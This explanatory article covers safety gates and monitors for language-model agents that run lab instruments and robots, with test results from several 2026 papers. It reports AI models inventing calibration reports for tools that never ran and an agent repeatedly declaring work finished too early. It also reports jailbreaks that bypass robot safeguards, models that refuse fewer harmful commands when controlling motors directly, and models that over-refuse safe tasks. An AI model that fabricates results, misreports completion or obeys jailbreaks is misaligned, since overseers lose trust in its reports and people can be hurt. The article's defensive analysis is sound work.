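The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar array made the wheels speed up, so the spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to slow them. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course. The navigators needed to know the *impulse* of each firing, which is the force multiplied by the time it lasts, to predict the spacecraft's path.

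Software on Earth calculated the impulse of each firing in pound-force seconds, but the specification required newton seconds, and the navigation software assumed that unit. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated every push by that factor. The firings also occurred 10 to 14 times more often than they had expected.

Formatting errors had kept the navigators from using these files for the first four months of the flight. Within a week of starting to use them in April 1999, the team saw signs that the numbers were too low. This was hard to confirm because the navigators measured speed from the Doppler shift of the radio signal, which reveals only motion towards or away from Earth, and most of the thrust was sideways. They discussed the discrepancy by email instead of using the project's formal system for reporting problems.

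The spacecraft's own software made the same calculation in the correct units and sent the results to Earth. The navigators did not know about these results until long after launch. The board concluded that comparing them with the tracking measurements early on might have uncovered the error.

The estimated altitude of the closest approach to Mars kept falling in the last days of the flight:

| Stage | Altitude at closest approach |
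|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction, on 15 September | 226 km |
| Estimates during the following week | 150 to 170 km |
| Lowest estimate about an hour before arrival | 110 km |
| Calculation after the loss, with the correct units | 57 km |

The board put the lowest survivable altitude at 80 km. Engineers discussed another course correction shortly before arrival, but they had not prepared or tested one, and the spacecraft's schedule left no time for it. On 23 September, the orbiter passed behind Mars and NASA never regained contact. Engineers found the units error six days later.

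The estimate of 110 km was still above the 80 km limit, so it would have passed a simple test. But it had dropped by more than 100 km in about a week, and that drop was itself a warning. A rule requiring engineers to act on such a drop could have prompted them to look for the cause sooner.

The rover drivers examined ground-level photographs as part of their review, but nobody on the orbiter project was assigned to compare the two sets of thruster data. For the next spacecraft, Mars Polar Lander, the board recommended checking the units in all data exchanged between the teams and comparing the main navigation results with those from other methods. Checking the units guards against the same mistake, and comparing methods may also reveal errors that nobody has thought to look for.

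## Laboratory instruments operated by language-model agents

JPL's engineers reviewed each Mars drive before sending it. A language model that runs a laboratory experiment may write a series of control programs, each based on the results of the last, and reviewing every program by hand would remove most of the benefit of using the model. A bad program can damage an instrument or crash a robot arm. It can also produce wrong data that look normal, and later experiments may build on them.

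### Choosing values and writing programs

Much of the automation in physics laboratories keeps the procedure fixed. For example, people write a program that fires a sequence of laser pulses, and an algorithm adjusts the pulse length or laser frequency to get the best signal. The algorithm can change only the settings that the program offers, and engineers can limit each one, as the drug library in an infusion pump does.

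A language model that writes new control code is harder to limit. Its program can operate any device it can access, in any order, and can calculate new values while it runs. One line may raise a voltage by a harmless amount, but a loop may repeat that line a thousand times. Searching the program's text for forbidden numbers is therefore not enough.

One solution is to keep the model from writing the code that operates the hardware. *PUDA* (2026) describes a laboratory system in which an *agent*, a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task, chooses named commands and supplies their values. Driver code that people have reviewed then operates the hardware. This limits the possible actions, but someone has to write a command for everything the agent might need. Researchers at Duke University instead let their agent write any program, and a gate checks what the program would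 do to the hardware.

### A token for every call

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Duke experiment, which uses an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The apparatus uses electric fields to hold ions (charged atoms or molecules) in a vacuum chamber. Laser pulses cool the ions, change their quantum state and read it out.

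The agent has no direct connection to the apparatus. Every request goes through a *safety filter*, a deterministic gate that forwards a request only if it has a valid authorization token. When the agent submits a new script, the filter works as follows:

1. It screens the code for forbidden commands.
2. It runs the script on a separate computer, where software models stand in for the devices. This produces a record of every operation the script would perform.
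3. It compares each frequency, amplitude, phase, voltage and digital pulse in that record with limits the operator has set for the device.
4. If every operation is within its limits, the filter issues a token. If any operation exceeds them, it blocks the script.

The token is valid for one call with exactly the contents that the filter checked. If the agent changed one voltage afterwards, the token would no longer match. This matters because settings can change after a check, as in the New York radiotherapy accident, where the hospital had tested the original plan but treated the patient with a revised one.

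If a script uses a device for which the operator has set no limits, the filter blocks the call and refers it to a person, who can approve it or add the device with suitable limits. The filter also blocks and refers calls when the simulator is unreachable. A person must always provide a token for instruments that the simulator does not cover and for actions with irreversible consequences, such as switching off the field that holds the ions.

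The agent cannot use some hardware at all. The filter rejects any script that operates the valve or the high-voltage line of the device that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The oven that supplies the atoms has a separate power supply that is not connected to the agent. Leaving out the connection is the strongest protection, because it works even if the limits or the simulator are wrong.

### How the filter performed

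Wang and colleagues tested the filter on a second trapped-ion system, at the University of Maryland, using the real control hardware but no signals from ions. They ran 1,932 scripts and about 250 further tests of the filter's internal interfaces. The filter approved all 631 scripts that were realistic calibration programs. It blocked every intended action beyond a configured limit, including actions in which the excess built up over a loop. Some scripts written to defeat the filter got through, and Wang and colleagues describe remaining gaps that they plan to narrow or close.

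They attribute the absence of false alarms to the design, in which fixed code makes every decision without a language model. Fixed code makes the filter consistent but not necessarily correct. If the operator sets a limit too tightly, the filter will reject a safe script that exceeds it every time. The 631 scripts also covered familiar procedures, so a laboratory with more unusual experiments should expect some false alarms.

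### What the filter does not judge

The filter cannot detect whether an experiment makes sense. For example, a script could fire a laser at a permitted power and a permitted frequency that the ion does not respond to. The simulator would record the commands correctly, but it does not model how light affects the ion, so it could not show that the measurement was useless.

The filter also relies on the operator to set the right limits. If an operator enters a limit of 10 volts instead of 1, the filter will approve a setting of 9. If the operator limits each device separately but not their total, the filter can miss a combined effect, such as two channels that are each within their limits but together put too much power into one laser beam. The filter also stores its approval of a script to avoid simulating it again, so the operator has to cancel old approvals after tightening a limit.

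The paper is inconsistent about devices with no declared limits. It states in its description of the filter that a person must review them, but its list of limitations treats undeclared devices as outside the filter's scope. A laboratory that adopts the system should test how it handles these devices.

Programs that choose their next step from a measurement are harder to check. The simulator has no real ion to measure, so it assumes one result and follows the resulting path. A program with 20 yes-or-no measurements could have 2²⁰ paths, or about a million, and a loop that repeats until a measurement succeeds has no fixed number of steps. The filter's guarantees do not cover paths it did not simulate, and it rejects scripts in which it detects such branching. The calibrations at Duke did not need branching because they fix every operation in advance. Some other experiments do, such as those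 that reset an ion according to its measured state.

### The calibrations that the agent built

Before an experiment, physicists have to find the right laser settings and check how well they control the ions. The Duke agent wrote the programs for this in five stages, each beginning with a short instruction.

| Stage | Purpose | Operator's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doppler cooling | Slow the ions with laser light | None |
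| Spectroscopy | Find the laser frequency that changes the ion's state | None |
| Sideband cooling | Remove most of the remaining motion | Take more data, set a threshold for the quality of the fit, shorten the sequence |
| Rabi flopping | Find the pulse length that flips the state | None |
| Ramsey interferometry | Measure how long the quantum state lasts | None |

The operator gave the agent starting information, such as the alignment of the lasers, the strength of the magnetic field and approximate initial values. During sideband cooling, random scatter in the readings made the results unstable, so the operator advised the agent to scan each peak and fit a curve to it instead of relying on single points. When the operator asked for a faster sequence, the agent rewrote the sequence and shortened it from about 80 milliseconds to 19.

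Each stage uses the results of earlier ones, so a wrong frequency from the second stage would affect everything after it. This makes it important to compare results with outside values. Wang and colleagues did not test the first stage separately, but the later pulse measurements were consistent with those from routine manual operation. The team still plans a systematic comparison with the laboratory's hand-written programs.

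The agent needed much more help with its next task, canceling magnetic noise from the 60 Hz mains supply by driving a coil with an opposing waveform. At first it adjusted only the overall strength and timing of the waveform, and it kept refining these two settings after this had stopped helping, although each frequency in the noise needed its own correction. The agent repeatedly declared the work finished too early, and the operator had to redirect it. The operator also spotted flaws in the curve fits that would have overstated the result.

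The evidence for the final result is stronger than the agent's own verdict. Without any correction, the signal from the ion first collapsed after about 180 microseconds. With the correction waveform, the measured coherence time (how long the quantum state lasts) was 1,483 microseconds. The team also measured 1,497 microseconds by starting each measurement at the same point in the mains cycle, which avoids the effect of the noise without cancelling it. The uncertainties are about 75 microseconds, so the results from these two quite different methods agree.

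Wang and colleagues later asked the same model several of the sub-problems as separate questions, and it answered them correctly. They conclude that the agent had the knowledge but did not recognize that its approach would make no further progress. This is plausible, but it rests on one campaign, and the separate questions were easier because somebody had already worked out what to ask. An agent's statement that a calibration has converged is therefore weak evidence. A fixed test of how well the curve fits the data is better, and Wang and colleagues suggest using a poor fit to trigger a reassessment of the problem.

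### Rules in code and rules in the prompt

The Advanced Photon Source, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, produces intense X-rays for experiments on materials. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, describe an agent system that analyses its data and can also move motors. Before the system sends a motor command, code on the control server makes five checks:

- whether the target position is within the permitted range
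- whether the motor has reached a limit switch
- whether the move covers more than half the motor's range
- whether the speed is within bounds
- whether a continuous movement would last too long

The researchers wrote 50 scenarios meant to provoke an unsafe command and ran each one with four language models, for a total of 200 trials. When the safety rules were only in the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives, the models issued dangerous commands in 15 trials. Nine of these were excessively large moves and four had targets outside the permitted range. All four models failed at least once. With the five checks in code, none of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command. Both versions of the test used a simulated controller.

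The zero result follows from the design. A rule in the prompt is text that influences a language model's output, and other text in the same prompt can outweigh it. The code, however, only compares numbers, and the agent can send motor commands only through it. If a motor's limit is 100 mm and the model requests 999 mm, the request fails the check in every trial, whatever the model has read.

The result of 0 in 200 therefore shows that the code worked on the kinds of command it was written to stop, and is not an estimate of a small failure rate. The checks would not help if someone had entered the wrong limit, or if a permitted move would hit equipment left in the way.

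The correct response in all 50 scenarios was to refuse, so a gate that blocked every command would also have scored zero. The test therefore measures sensitivity but not specificity. The rule against moves of more than half the range would presumably block some legitimate moves, but Tripathi and colleagues do not report how often. The Duke test is more informative about specificity because it included legitimate scripts.

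### Reports of calibrations that never ran

The same researchers found that language models, when asked to compare two calibrations, sometimes returned a complete report even though the commands had never run. The report included a table of detector positions, the sizes of output files that did not exist, and a verdict that the files were identical. No limit on motors could solve this problem.

One cause was the gateway that connects the facility to the models. It could drop a model's request to run a tool without reporting the loss, and the model would then describe results as though the tool had run. Checking whether the numbers were plausible would not have helped, because invented numbers can be plausible.

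APEXA's guard relies on a record of which tools ran. If a model's reply contains a tool request but no tool ran in that turn, the software withholds the reply and makes the model try again. After repeated failures, the software tells the user that no tool ran. Models write tool requests in different formats, so the software recognizes several of them to avoid overlooking an unusually formatted request.

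The system can also stop when an input is missing. In one run, it could not download a file describing a crystal's structure, and no tool had produced one. It reported the missing file instead of fitting the data to a structure it did not have.

The guard's trigger, as Tripathi and colleagues describe it, is fairly narrow. It might miss a reply that invented a result without requesting any tool, or one that described two calibrations when only one had run. A stricter system could copy every number in a report directly from the tools' output files and let the model write only the surrounding text.

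Proof that a tool ran does not show that its answer is right. Tripathi and colleagues point out that a fitting program can report success yet return almost the same value it started with. Repeating the fit from several starting values would help reveal this failure, because the answers would differ.

### Two calibration standards

To calibrate an X-ray detector, scientists pass the beam through a powder with a known crystal structure. The powder scatters the X-rays into rings, and software uses the rings' size and position to calculate the detector's distance from the powder and where the beam hits the detector.

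APEXA did this with two powders, cerium dioxide and lanthanum hexaboride. The two distances, both about 900 mm, agreed to within 0.03 mm. The powders produce different rings, so the agreement is good evidence against a mistake that affects only one of them, such as a wrong entry for its crystal structure.

Agreement between the two distances does not rule out an error that affects both. At small angles, the calculated distance is inversely proportional to the X-ray wavelength. If the software used a wavelength 0.1% too short, both distances would come out about 0.9 mm too long. They would still agree, even though this error is 30 times the difference between them.

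The system also rejected two calibrations, one with each powder, because they were physically impossible. Their beam centres were shifted or negative, and the error in fitting the rings was around 10⁻³, compared with about 10⁻⁶ in a good run. A fixed threshold can easily catch errors this large. To catch smaller ones, the system could compare each result with recent ones, much as radiotherapy staff can compare the couch position with those from previous days. The distances in this series' valid calibrations were stable to within 0.02 mm, so a sudden change of half a millimetre would stand out.

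### Turning written rules into checks

Many laboratory safety rules exist only as sentences in manuals, unlike a motor's range, which is already a number. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate such sentences into fields that software can check. One example is the rule that hydrochloric acid must not be mixed with sodium hypochlorite (bleach), because the two release toxic chlorine gas.

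| Field | Value for this rule |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block the action |

Conventional code then turns the fields into a runtime monitor. The code uses the type of rule to select a check from a library, and the list of actions to determine when the check applies. Before the robot pours acid into a beaker, the monitor looks up the beaker's contents and blocks the action if it finds bleach. The language model translates the rule before the experiment, so it has no part in deciding whether to block an action.

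Yang and colleagues tested the monitors on 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios. They compared LabGuard with a simple program that matches fixed word patterns and with translations known to be correct.

| Source of the translation | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) | Safe scenarios flagged (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Word patterns | 34 | 9 |
| LabGuard | 41 | 7 |
| Correct translations | 54 | 4 |

LabGuard missed 29 unsafe scenarios. Better translation would have caught 13 of them. It missed the other 16 even with correct translations because the library had no suitable check, such as one for reactions that give off heat. A better language model would not catch these unless someone also added the missing checks.

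The paper's abstract reports that LabGuard "reduces unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%". Both figures come from runs with monitors. In the 39.5% runs, the monitors were built from translations by a model without the special training, so the difference measures the benefit of better translation, not the effect of switching the monitors on.

All these tests took place in simulation, where the software knows what every container holds. In a real laboratory, someone may have mislabeled a bottle, and the monitor would then check the wrong substance. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) notes that a correct workflow can also become unsafe if the software does not check live conditions, such as whether a machine has cooled down. A temperature sensor can detect that, but identifying the liquid in a beaker is much harder.

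### Rehearsing a protocol on a digital twin

Many biology experiments follow a protocol, a list of steps such as adding liquids to the small wells of a plastic plate and moving the plate between machines. In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) had language models write protocols for a robotic laboratory at Argonne. Each protocol had to run without errors on a digital twin before it reached the real robots.

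The twin uses the laboratory's normal control software but sends the commands to simulated robots. It detects collisions, missing plates and positions an arm cannot reach. When it finds an error, it sends a description to the language model, which revises the protocol and tries again.

The main test was PCR, a method of copying DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it. Five of the six models, all but GPT-5, did not open the heating machine and the plate reader before the robot arm inserted a plate. On real equipment, the arm would have pushed the plate into a closed machine. The simulation caught these errors, and the models corrected them within three attempts.

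The researchers also tried replacing the simulation with the model's own review. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plan that would have put two plates in the reader at once. The model found that conflict, rearranged the steps and reported that the protocol was ready, but the arm would still have pushed plates into closed machines, and some plates would have been turned the wrong way. This was a single test of a 2025 model, and newer models may do better. But a model that omits a step when writing a plan may easily miss the omission when reviewing it.

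A researcher caught a scientific error that the simulation missed. One language model had left out the step that peels the seal off the plate before the reader measures it. The robots could have carried out the other steps without a collision, but the readings would have been wrong. The simulation does not cover liquids, chemistry or biology, so Hsu and colleagues still have a person review every protocol that passes.

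Li and colleagues describe a similar failure in an earlier study of a pipetting robot. A script ran without errors in the manufacturer's simulator only because it avoided the operations that had previously failed. A model that revises its work until a simulator accepts it can exploit gaps in the simulator, as an insulin controller trained on simulated patients can. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes a simulation gate with limits on container volumes, clearances and stirring speeds, and a table of chemicals that must not be combined. Such a gate would detect more hazards but still miss a forgotten seal.

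Hsu and colleagues also ran a PCR protocol on the real robots. The wells with DNA gave a strong signal, the control wells stayed at the background level, and the readings were consistent with those from a manual experiment.

### Contaminated controls and failed pipetting

A PCR plate normally includes a control well without the DNA that the experiment copies. If this well gives a signal, something has contaminated the plate. A robot can cause this contamination by using the same pipette tip for a DNA sample and then the control. A simulation of the robots would not detect the error, because the movements are all physically possible.

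*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 rules for errors of this kind, one of which requires a fresh tip between the DNA and the control. A language model checks a protocol's code against each rule. The researchers tested five models on 24 protocols, 13 of which contained a planted error.

All five models found all 13 errors. They also flagged two protocols from the robot manufacturer's tutorials that the researchers had counted as correct but that reused tips in a way that broke the rules. Each model wrongly flagged one to three of the nine remaining correct protocols. Without the written rules, the models still found the planted errors but wrongly flagged three to eight correct protocols. A conventional program that searched the code for set patterns missed five errors, most of which could be detected only by following the code's logic. The written rules therefore improved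 specificity, while most of the sensitivity came from the language model itself.

Each planted error broke exactly one of the 22 rules. The test shows how well the system applies rules that people have thought of, but provides little evidence about other errors.

A correct protocol can also fail because a tip is missing or some of the liquid stays in it. Expensive pipetting robots detect this by measuring pressure. Setty and colleagues used a low-cost robot without a pressure sensor, so they pointed a camera at it. Their software compares four pictures of the tip at each well with pictures of normal pipetting. The check doesn't rely on the robot's own log, which would record the step as complete.

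The camera software caught 23 of 36 planted failures but also flagged 6 of 10 normal wells. If 10 of 1,000 wells failed, those rates would produce about 6 correct alarms and 594 false ones. A flag therefore sends the pictures to a language model that can interpret images, and only that model's verdict can pause the run.

In live tests with red and yellow dye, this arrangement caught three of five partial dispensing failures for each colour. When the model examined every well instead of only the flagged ones, it caught all five. With water, it caught none of five when examining only flagged wells and one of five when examining every well, because a clear liquid in a clear tip is almost invisible from the side. Air bubbles were also hard to detect, and the camera software found only one of six in recorded tests.

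The live system sets its baseline for normal pipetting from the first six wells of each run. It can tolerate one bad well among them, but a fault present from the start could pass as normal. When the system triggers a pause, the robot stops about 13 seconds later, at the end of the step for that well, which is too late to save the well but soon enough to protect the next one. For water, Setty and colleagues suggest adding a second camera above the plate, which could show whether the liquid had reached the well.

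## Robots that take plans from language models

An operator can set a limit for each laboratory instrument that an agent may use. A robot that fetches things in a home or works beside people in a factory is harder to limit, because it handles objects nobody listed in advance and the people around it move unpredictably. It may also take requests in ordinary language, which leave a lot out. For example, "Bring the hot coffee to my daughter" omits the daughter's age, and the request is routine if she is 30 but dangerous if she is two.

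### From a request to the motors

A robot of this kind typically turns a request into movement in four steps:

1. Software converts speech to text, and a language model writes a plan, such as going to the kitchen, picking up the cup, going to the bedroom and handing the cup over.
2. Cameras and other sensors locate the cup, the furniture and the people.
3. A motion planner, usually a conventional algorithm, turns each action into a path with target positions and speeds.
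4. A controller compares those targets with the robot's actual position, often hundreds of times a second, and adjusts the motors.

Some robots instead use a single learned model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, so there is no written plan to check.

Engineers can put a check at any of these steps, but different information is available at each one. A check on the request can consider that the coffee is hot and the recipient may be a child, but not that somebody will step in front of the robot ten seconds later. A check on the motion can respond to that person almost at once, but it uses only positions and speeds, so it treats a cup of bleach like a cup of water.

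Language models refuse some harmful requests without any outside check, but they refuse less often when they control the robot more directly. Li and colleagues cite simulations by Sun and colleagues in which seven frontier models refused 73% of harmful robot instructions phrased as text requests. The models refused 25% when they had to write a program and 18–19% when they set the arm's position or joint angles directly. In a test by Grover on a real arm, GPT-6 Astra declined 15 hazardous instructions when asked beforehand whether it would carry them out. When it was issuing joint targets, it refused none of them and carried out the harmful action in four cases. This is a reason to decide separately whether to accept a request, before planning starts.

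### SafeGate: a decision before planning

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, describe SafeGate, which makes such a decision. A language model first lists the hazards. It receives the request, a description of the scene, any known facts about the user, and the robot's abilities. It considers the task by itself, then in that place, then with that user, and each time it looks for four kinds of hazard:

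- physical injury or damage
- psychological harm, including loss of privacy
- tasks beyond what the robot can safely do
- dangerous after-effects, such as an object left where someone will trip over it

The model's instructions tell it to record missing facts instead of assuming they are harmless. Obi and colleagues adapted the categories from ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, and ISO 12100, a general standard for machinery.

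SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template in a library written by people. The template contains conditions that would prevent the hazard. Finally, fixed code makes one of three decisions:

- It rejects the request if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, as with throwing a knife at someone.
- It defers if a critical fact is missing, if a hazard has no template, or if the model is unsure about a critical hazard or about whether a severe one can be prevented. The user then answers a question or adds a template.
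- It accepts every other request.

For the coffee, the model should list the risk of a burn and the daughter's unknown age, and SafeGate would then ask how old she is.

A deterministic gate makes the final decision, but it works from a language model's list of dangers rather than comparing an instrument's actual commands with limits. If the model misses a hazard and nothing else triggers a rule, the gate accepts the request.

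### The task safety contract

SafeGate gives each accepted request a *task safety contract*, a set of conditions taken from the matching templates. There are three kinds of condition, shown here with invented examples for the coffee.

| Condition | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Must hold in every state | The cup is upright |
| Guard | Must hold before a particular action | The recipient is seated before the robot hands over the cup |
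| Abort condition | Stops the robot if it becomes true | A child is within half a metre of the cup |

The planner receives these conditions as instructions. Before the robot moves, software steps through the plan and tracks where the robot and objects would be, which objects are hot or sharp, and how far away people are. If the plan breaks a condition, the planner tries to repair the plan. After a set number of failed repairs, SafeGate rejects the request.

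A runtime monitor tests the conditions again before and after each action. If it finds a violation, it stops the robot and blocks all further actions, so the planner cannot override it. However, if carrying the cup to the bedroom is one action that takes 20 seconds, the cup could tip over halfway and the monitor would not respond until the end, so faster checks have to cover the movement itself.

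### Error rates on 230 requests

Obi and colleagues tested the decision stages on 230 synthetic tasks, which they labelled safe, unsafe or ambiguous. They compared SafeGate with two language models given safety prompts, and with SELP and RoboGuard, two systems that check plans against formal rules.

| System | Unsafe tasks accepted (of 100) | Safe tasks refused or deferred (of 83) | Ambiguous tasks deferred |
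|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 (7%) | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 40 (48%) | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 73 (88%) | 72% |
| SELP | 26 | 12 (14%) | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 (25%) | Cannot defer |

(The deferral rates imply 46 ambiguous tasks, which brings the total to 229, not 230.)

SafeGate has the best combination of the two error rates. GPT-4o alone also blocked every unsafe task, but it held up nearly half of the safe ones. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o, so the difference between SafeGate and GPT-4o alone comes from the structure around the model. Even at a 7% rate, a household that made ten safe requests a day would get about five needless refusals or questions a week.

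SafeGate did worst on the ambiguous tasks. The correct response was to ask for more information, and it did so in only 28% of them. Obi and colleagues say that it accepted the tasks it could resolve by reasoning. But if the missing fact mattered, accepting the task was a mistake, and the zero in the table does not include it.

Even with an observed rate of zero, the true rate on similar tasks could be as high as about 3%. The same team wrote the first version of the template library and assembled the benchmark, so both may reflect the same ideas about which hazards matter. Tasks from an outside group would be a better hazard test.

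Obi and colleagues also ran 30 hazardous scenarios in a household simulator. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard accepted 28. Like the APEXA test of motor commands, this test measures only sensitivity. The evidence for the contracts is thinner because Obi and colleagues describe their real-robot tests only qualitatively.

### RoboGuard: rules in formal logic

RoboGuard checks the plan instead of the request. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tests it mainly against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

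The designer supplies a few general rules in plain English, such as avoiding hazardous areas. A language model applies each rule to the robot's current map and translates it into *linear temporal logic*, a formal notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. For example, if the map shows building work in region 2, the model might produce a formula that means "never go to region 2". This model does not receive the user's request, so a malicious request cannot make it drop a rule.

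Conventional code then converts the formulas into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The code feeds the plan's actions through the automaton one at a time. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces the plan with one that satisfies the formulas.

In simulation, an automated jailbreak made the unprotected robot carry out harmful plans in 92.3% of trials. With RoboGuard, the rate fell to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker had full access to RoboGuard's internal state. The robot still completed every safe task. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, so the remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable formulas. Some of these cases required the model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon.

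These results look much better than the 39 unsafe tasks that RoboGuard accepted in the SafeGate comparison, but the tests differed. Ravichandran and colleagues used seven kinds of deliberate harm, such as blocking an emergency exit, and RoboGuard's rules were well suited to these. Many of the hazards in the SafeGate comparison come from missing information or after-effects. Li and colleagues also cite a test by Yeke and colleagues in which RoboGuard reduced the success rate of the same jailbreak method from 81% to 31%, but another method, conceptual deception, still succeeded 94% of the time. RoboGuard's published error rates are therefore a poor guide to how it handles hazards and attacks outside each test.

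### Computing where the robot could go

A sound plan can still end in a collision if someone walks into the robot's path. *Reachability analysis* computes every state the robot could enter within a set time and rejects the plan if any of those states is forbidden. When people are nearby, it also computes everywhere they could be in that time. A hand that moves at up to 1.6 m/s, for instance, could be anywhere within 0.8 metres of its present position after half a second.

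The exact set of reachable states is generally impossible to compute, so the software computes a larger set that is certain to contain it. The check therefore raises some false alarms, but it cannot miss a collision as long as the assumptions about the robot and the people hold.

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, use this method in a system called SARA shield. Its basic version, which aims to prevent any contact with a moving arm, repeats these steps in every control cycle:

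1. Take the next short piece of the intended movement and add a complete braking manoeuvre to the end of it.
2. Compute all the space that the arm and the person could occupy during both.
3. If the two spaces do not overlap, make the intended movement.
4. If they overlap, follow the braking manoeuvre from the last cycle that passed.

The arm starts at rest and moves only when a stop has already passed the check, so the argument holds for every later cycle. The stop acts as a fallback controller.

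Avoiding all contact would rule out many shared tasks, so Thumm and colleagues also allow contact if the arm's energy is too low to injure the person. The permitted energy depends on the body part and on whether the arm could trap it against something. They cite experiments in which safe contact forces were up to 20 times higher when the person could move freely.

### Control barrier functions and stopping distance

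A *control barrier function* achieves a similar result without computing a whole set of future states. It is a number *h*, calculated from the current state, that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The robot may carry out a command only if

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. As *h* approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, built this condition into an optimiser that runs in real time and also pursues the robot's task.

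Suppose a robot moves towards a fixed obstacle at 1 m/s. It takes 0.1 s to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². It travels 1 × 0.1, or 0.1 m, before it starts to brake and 1² ÷ (2 × 2), or 0.25 m, while braking, so it needs 0.35 m to stop. At speed *v*, with reaction time *T*, braking *a* and distance *d* to the obstacle, a suitable function is

*h* = *d* − *vT* − *v*²/(2*a*).

At 1 m/s and 0.5 m from the obstacle, *h* is 0.15 m and the robot can still stop. At 0.3 m, *h* is −0.05 m, so the software must slow the robot before it gets that close or refuse the plan. Setting *h* to zero gives the highest safe speed at each distance:

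| Distance to the obstacle | Highest speed from which the robot can stop |
|---|---|
| 0.60 m | 1.36 m/s |
| 0.35 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0.72 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.46 m/s |

The constant α determines how early the robot starts to slow down. At a steady 1 m/s, *h* falls by 1 metre per second. If α is 2 per second, the condition allows this speed only while *h* is at least 0.5 m, so the robot starts braking 0.85 m from the obstacle. If α is 10 per second, the robot can keep its speed until it is 0.45 m away and must then brake harder.

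The function *h* must include speed as well as distance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the condition can restrict a command only if the command directly affects the rate of change of *h*. Motor commands set the robot's acceleration, which changes its speed at once but its distance only later. If *h* were the distance alone, the condition would not limit the acceleration. Engineers can also solve this with higher-order barrier functions, which are more complex.

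A robot must keep farther from people than from fixed obstacles, because people can move towards it while it is stopping. The robot in the example takes 0.6 s to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 0.96 m in that time. This raises the required distance from 0.35 to 1.31 m, before any margin for measurement error.

### What the guarantee assumes

Both methods provide mathematical proofs, but these apply to a model of the robot and to the positions its sensors report. If a heavy load reduces the braking in the example from 2 to 1 m/s², the robot needs 0.6 m to stop instead of 0.35 m. If the camera's picture is 0.1 s older than the software assumes, the robot is 0.1 m closer to a fixed obstacle than calculated, and a walking person may be another 0.16 m closer. A person hidden behind a shelf may not be included in the calculation.

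Thumm and colleagues therefore assume a maximum measurement error and a maximum delay, which the installer has to determine for the actual sensors. A second type of sensor helps to detect faults in the first. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) track people with a camera and confirm their position with a radar sensor.

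Sometimes no command meets every condition. This can happen when the safety condition conflicts with the limits of the motors (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*), or when someone suddenly appears close to the robot. Parma and colleagues' main controller then brakes as hard as the motors allow, which is the safest response available but may not prevent a collision.

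### Industrial safety standards

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which recently absorbed ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work with people. The standard describes two ways for robots and people to share a workspace. In *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot slows down or stops so that it never touches a person while moving. In *power and force limiting*, contact may occur, but its force, pressure or energy must stay below set limits. The barrier function in the stopping example is a simple form of the first approach, and SARA shield's energy limits belong to the second.

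Parma and colleagues use a person's measured acceleration to calculate how close the person and the robot would get during an emergency stop. The usual industrial method assumes that the person keeps moving at a constant speed. In 15,000 simulated seconds, a controller based on the usual method completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task, while one of the new controllers completed 994. But that controller let the arm swing away from its planned path, where it could hit something else. A second version limits these detours. It reduced the average path error by 63% in simulation and by about half in a trial on a real arm.

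Following the standard's simplest options may not be enough to make contact safe. Thumm and colleagues examined the final draft of the 2024 edition, which treats any contact as safe in a reduced-speed mode below 0.25 m/s. They argue that a heavy robot can exceed the contact force limits even at that speed, and that the mode is suitable only for blunt shapes. They also say the draft's energy calculation is wrong to use half of the robot's total mass.

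These rules cover movement and contact, but not the purpose of a task. A robot could keep its distance, move slowly and still deliver bleach to a child, so motion checks do not replace a check on the request.

### Judging whether a task succeeded

After a robot attempts a task, a person or a program has to decide whether it succeeded. Developers increasingly use vision-language models, which interpret images as well as text, to make this judgment. The result may trigger another attempt or determine which examples are used to train the next version of the robot.

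*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, nearly all of which include both known successes and known failures. It scored them on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge identifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, so it was wrong about once in four attempts. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

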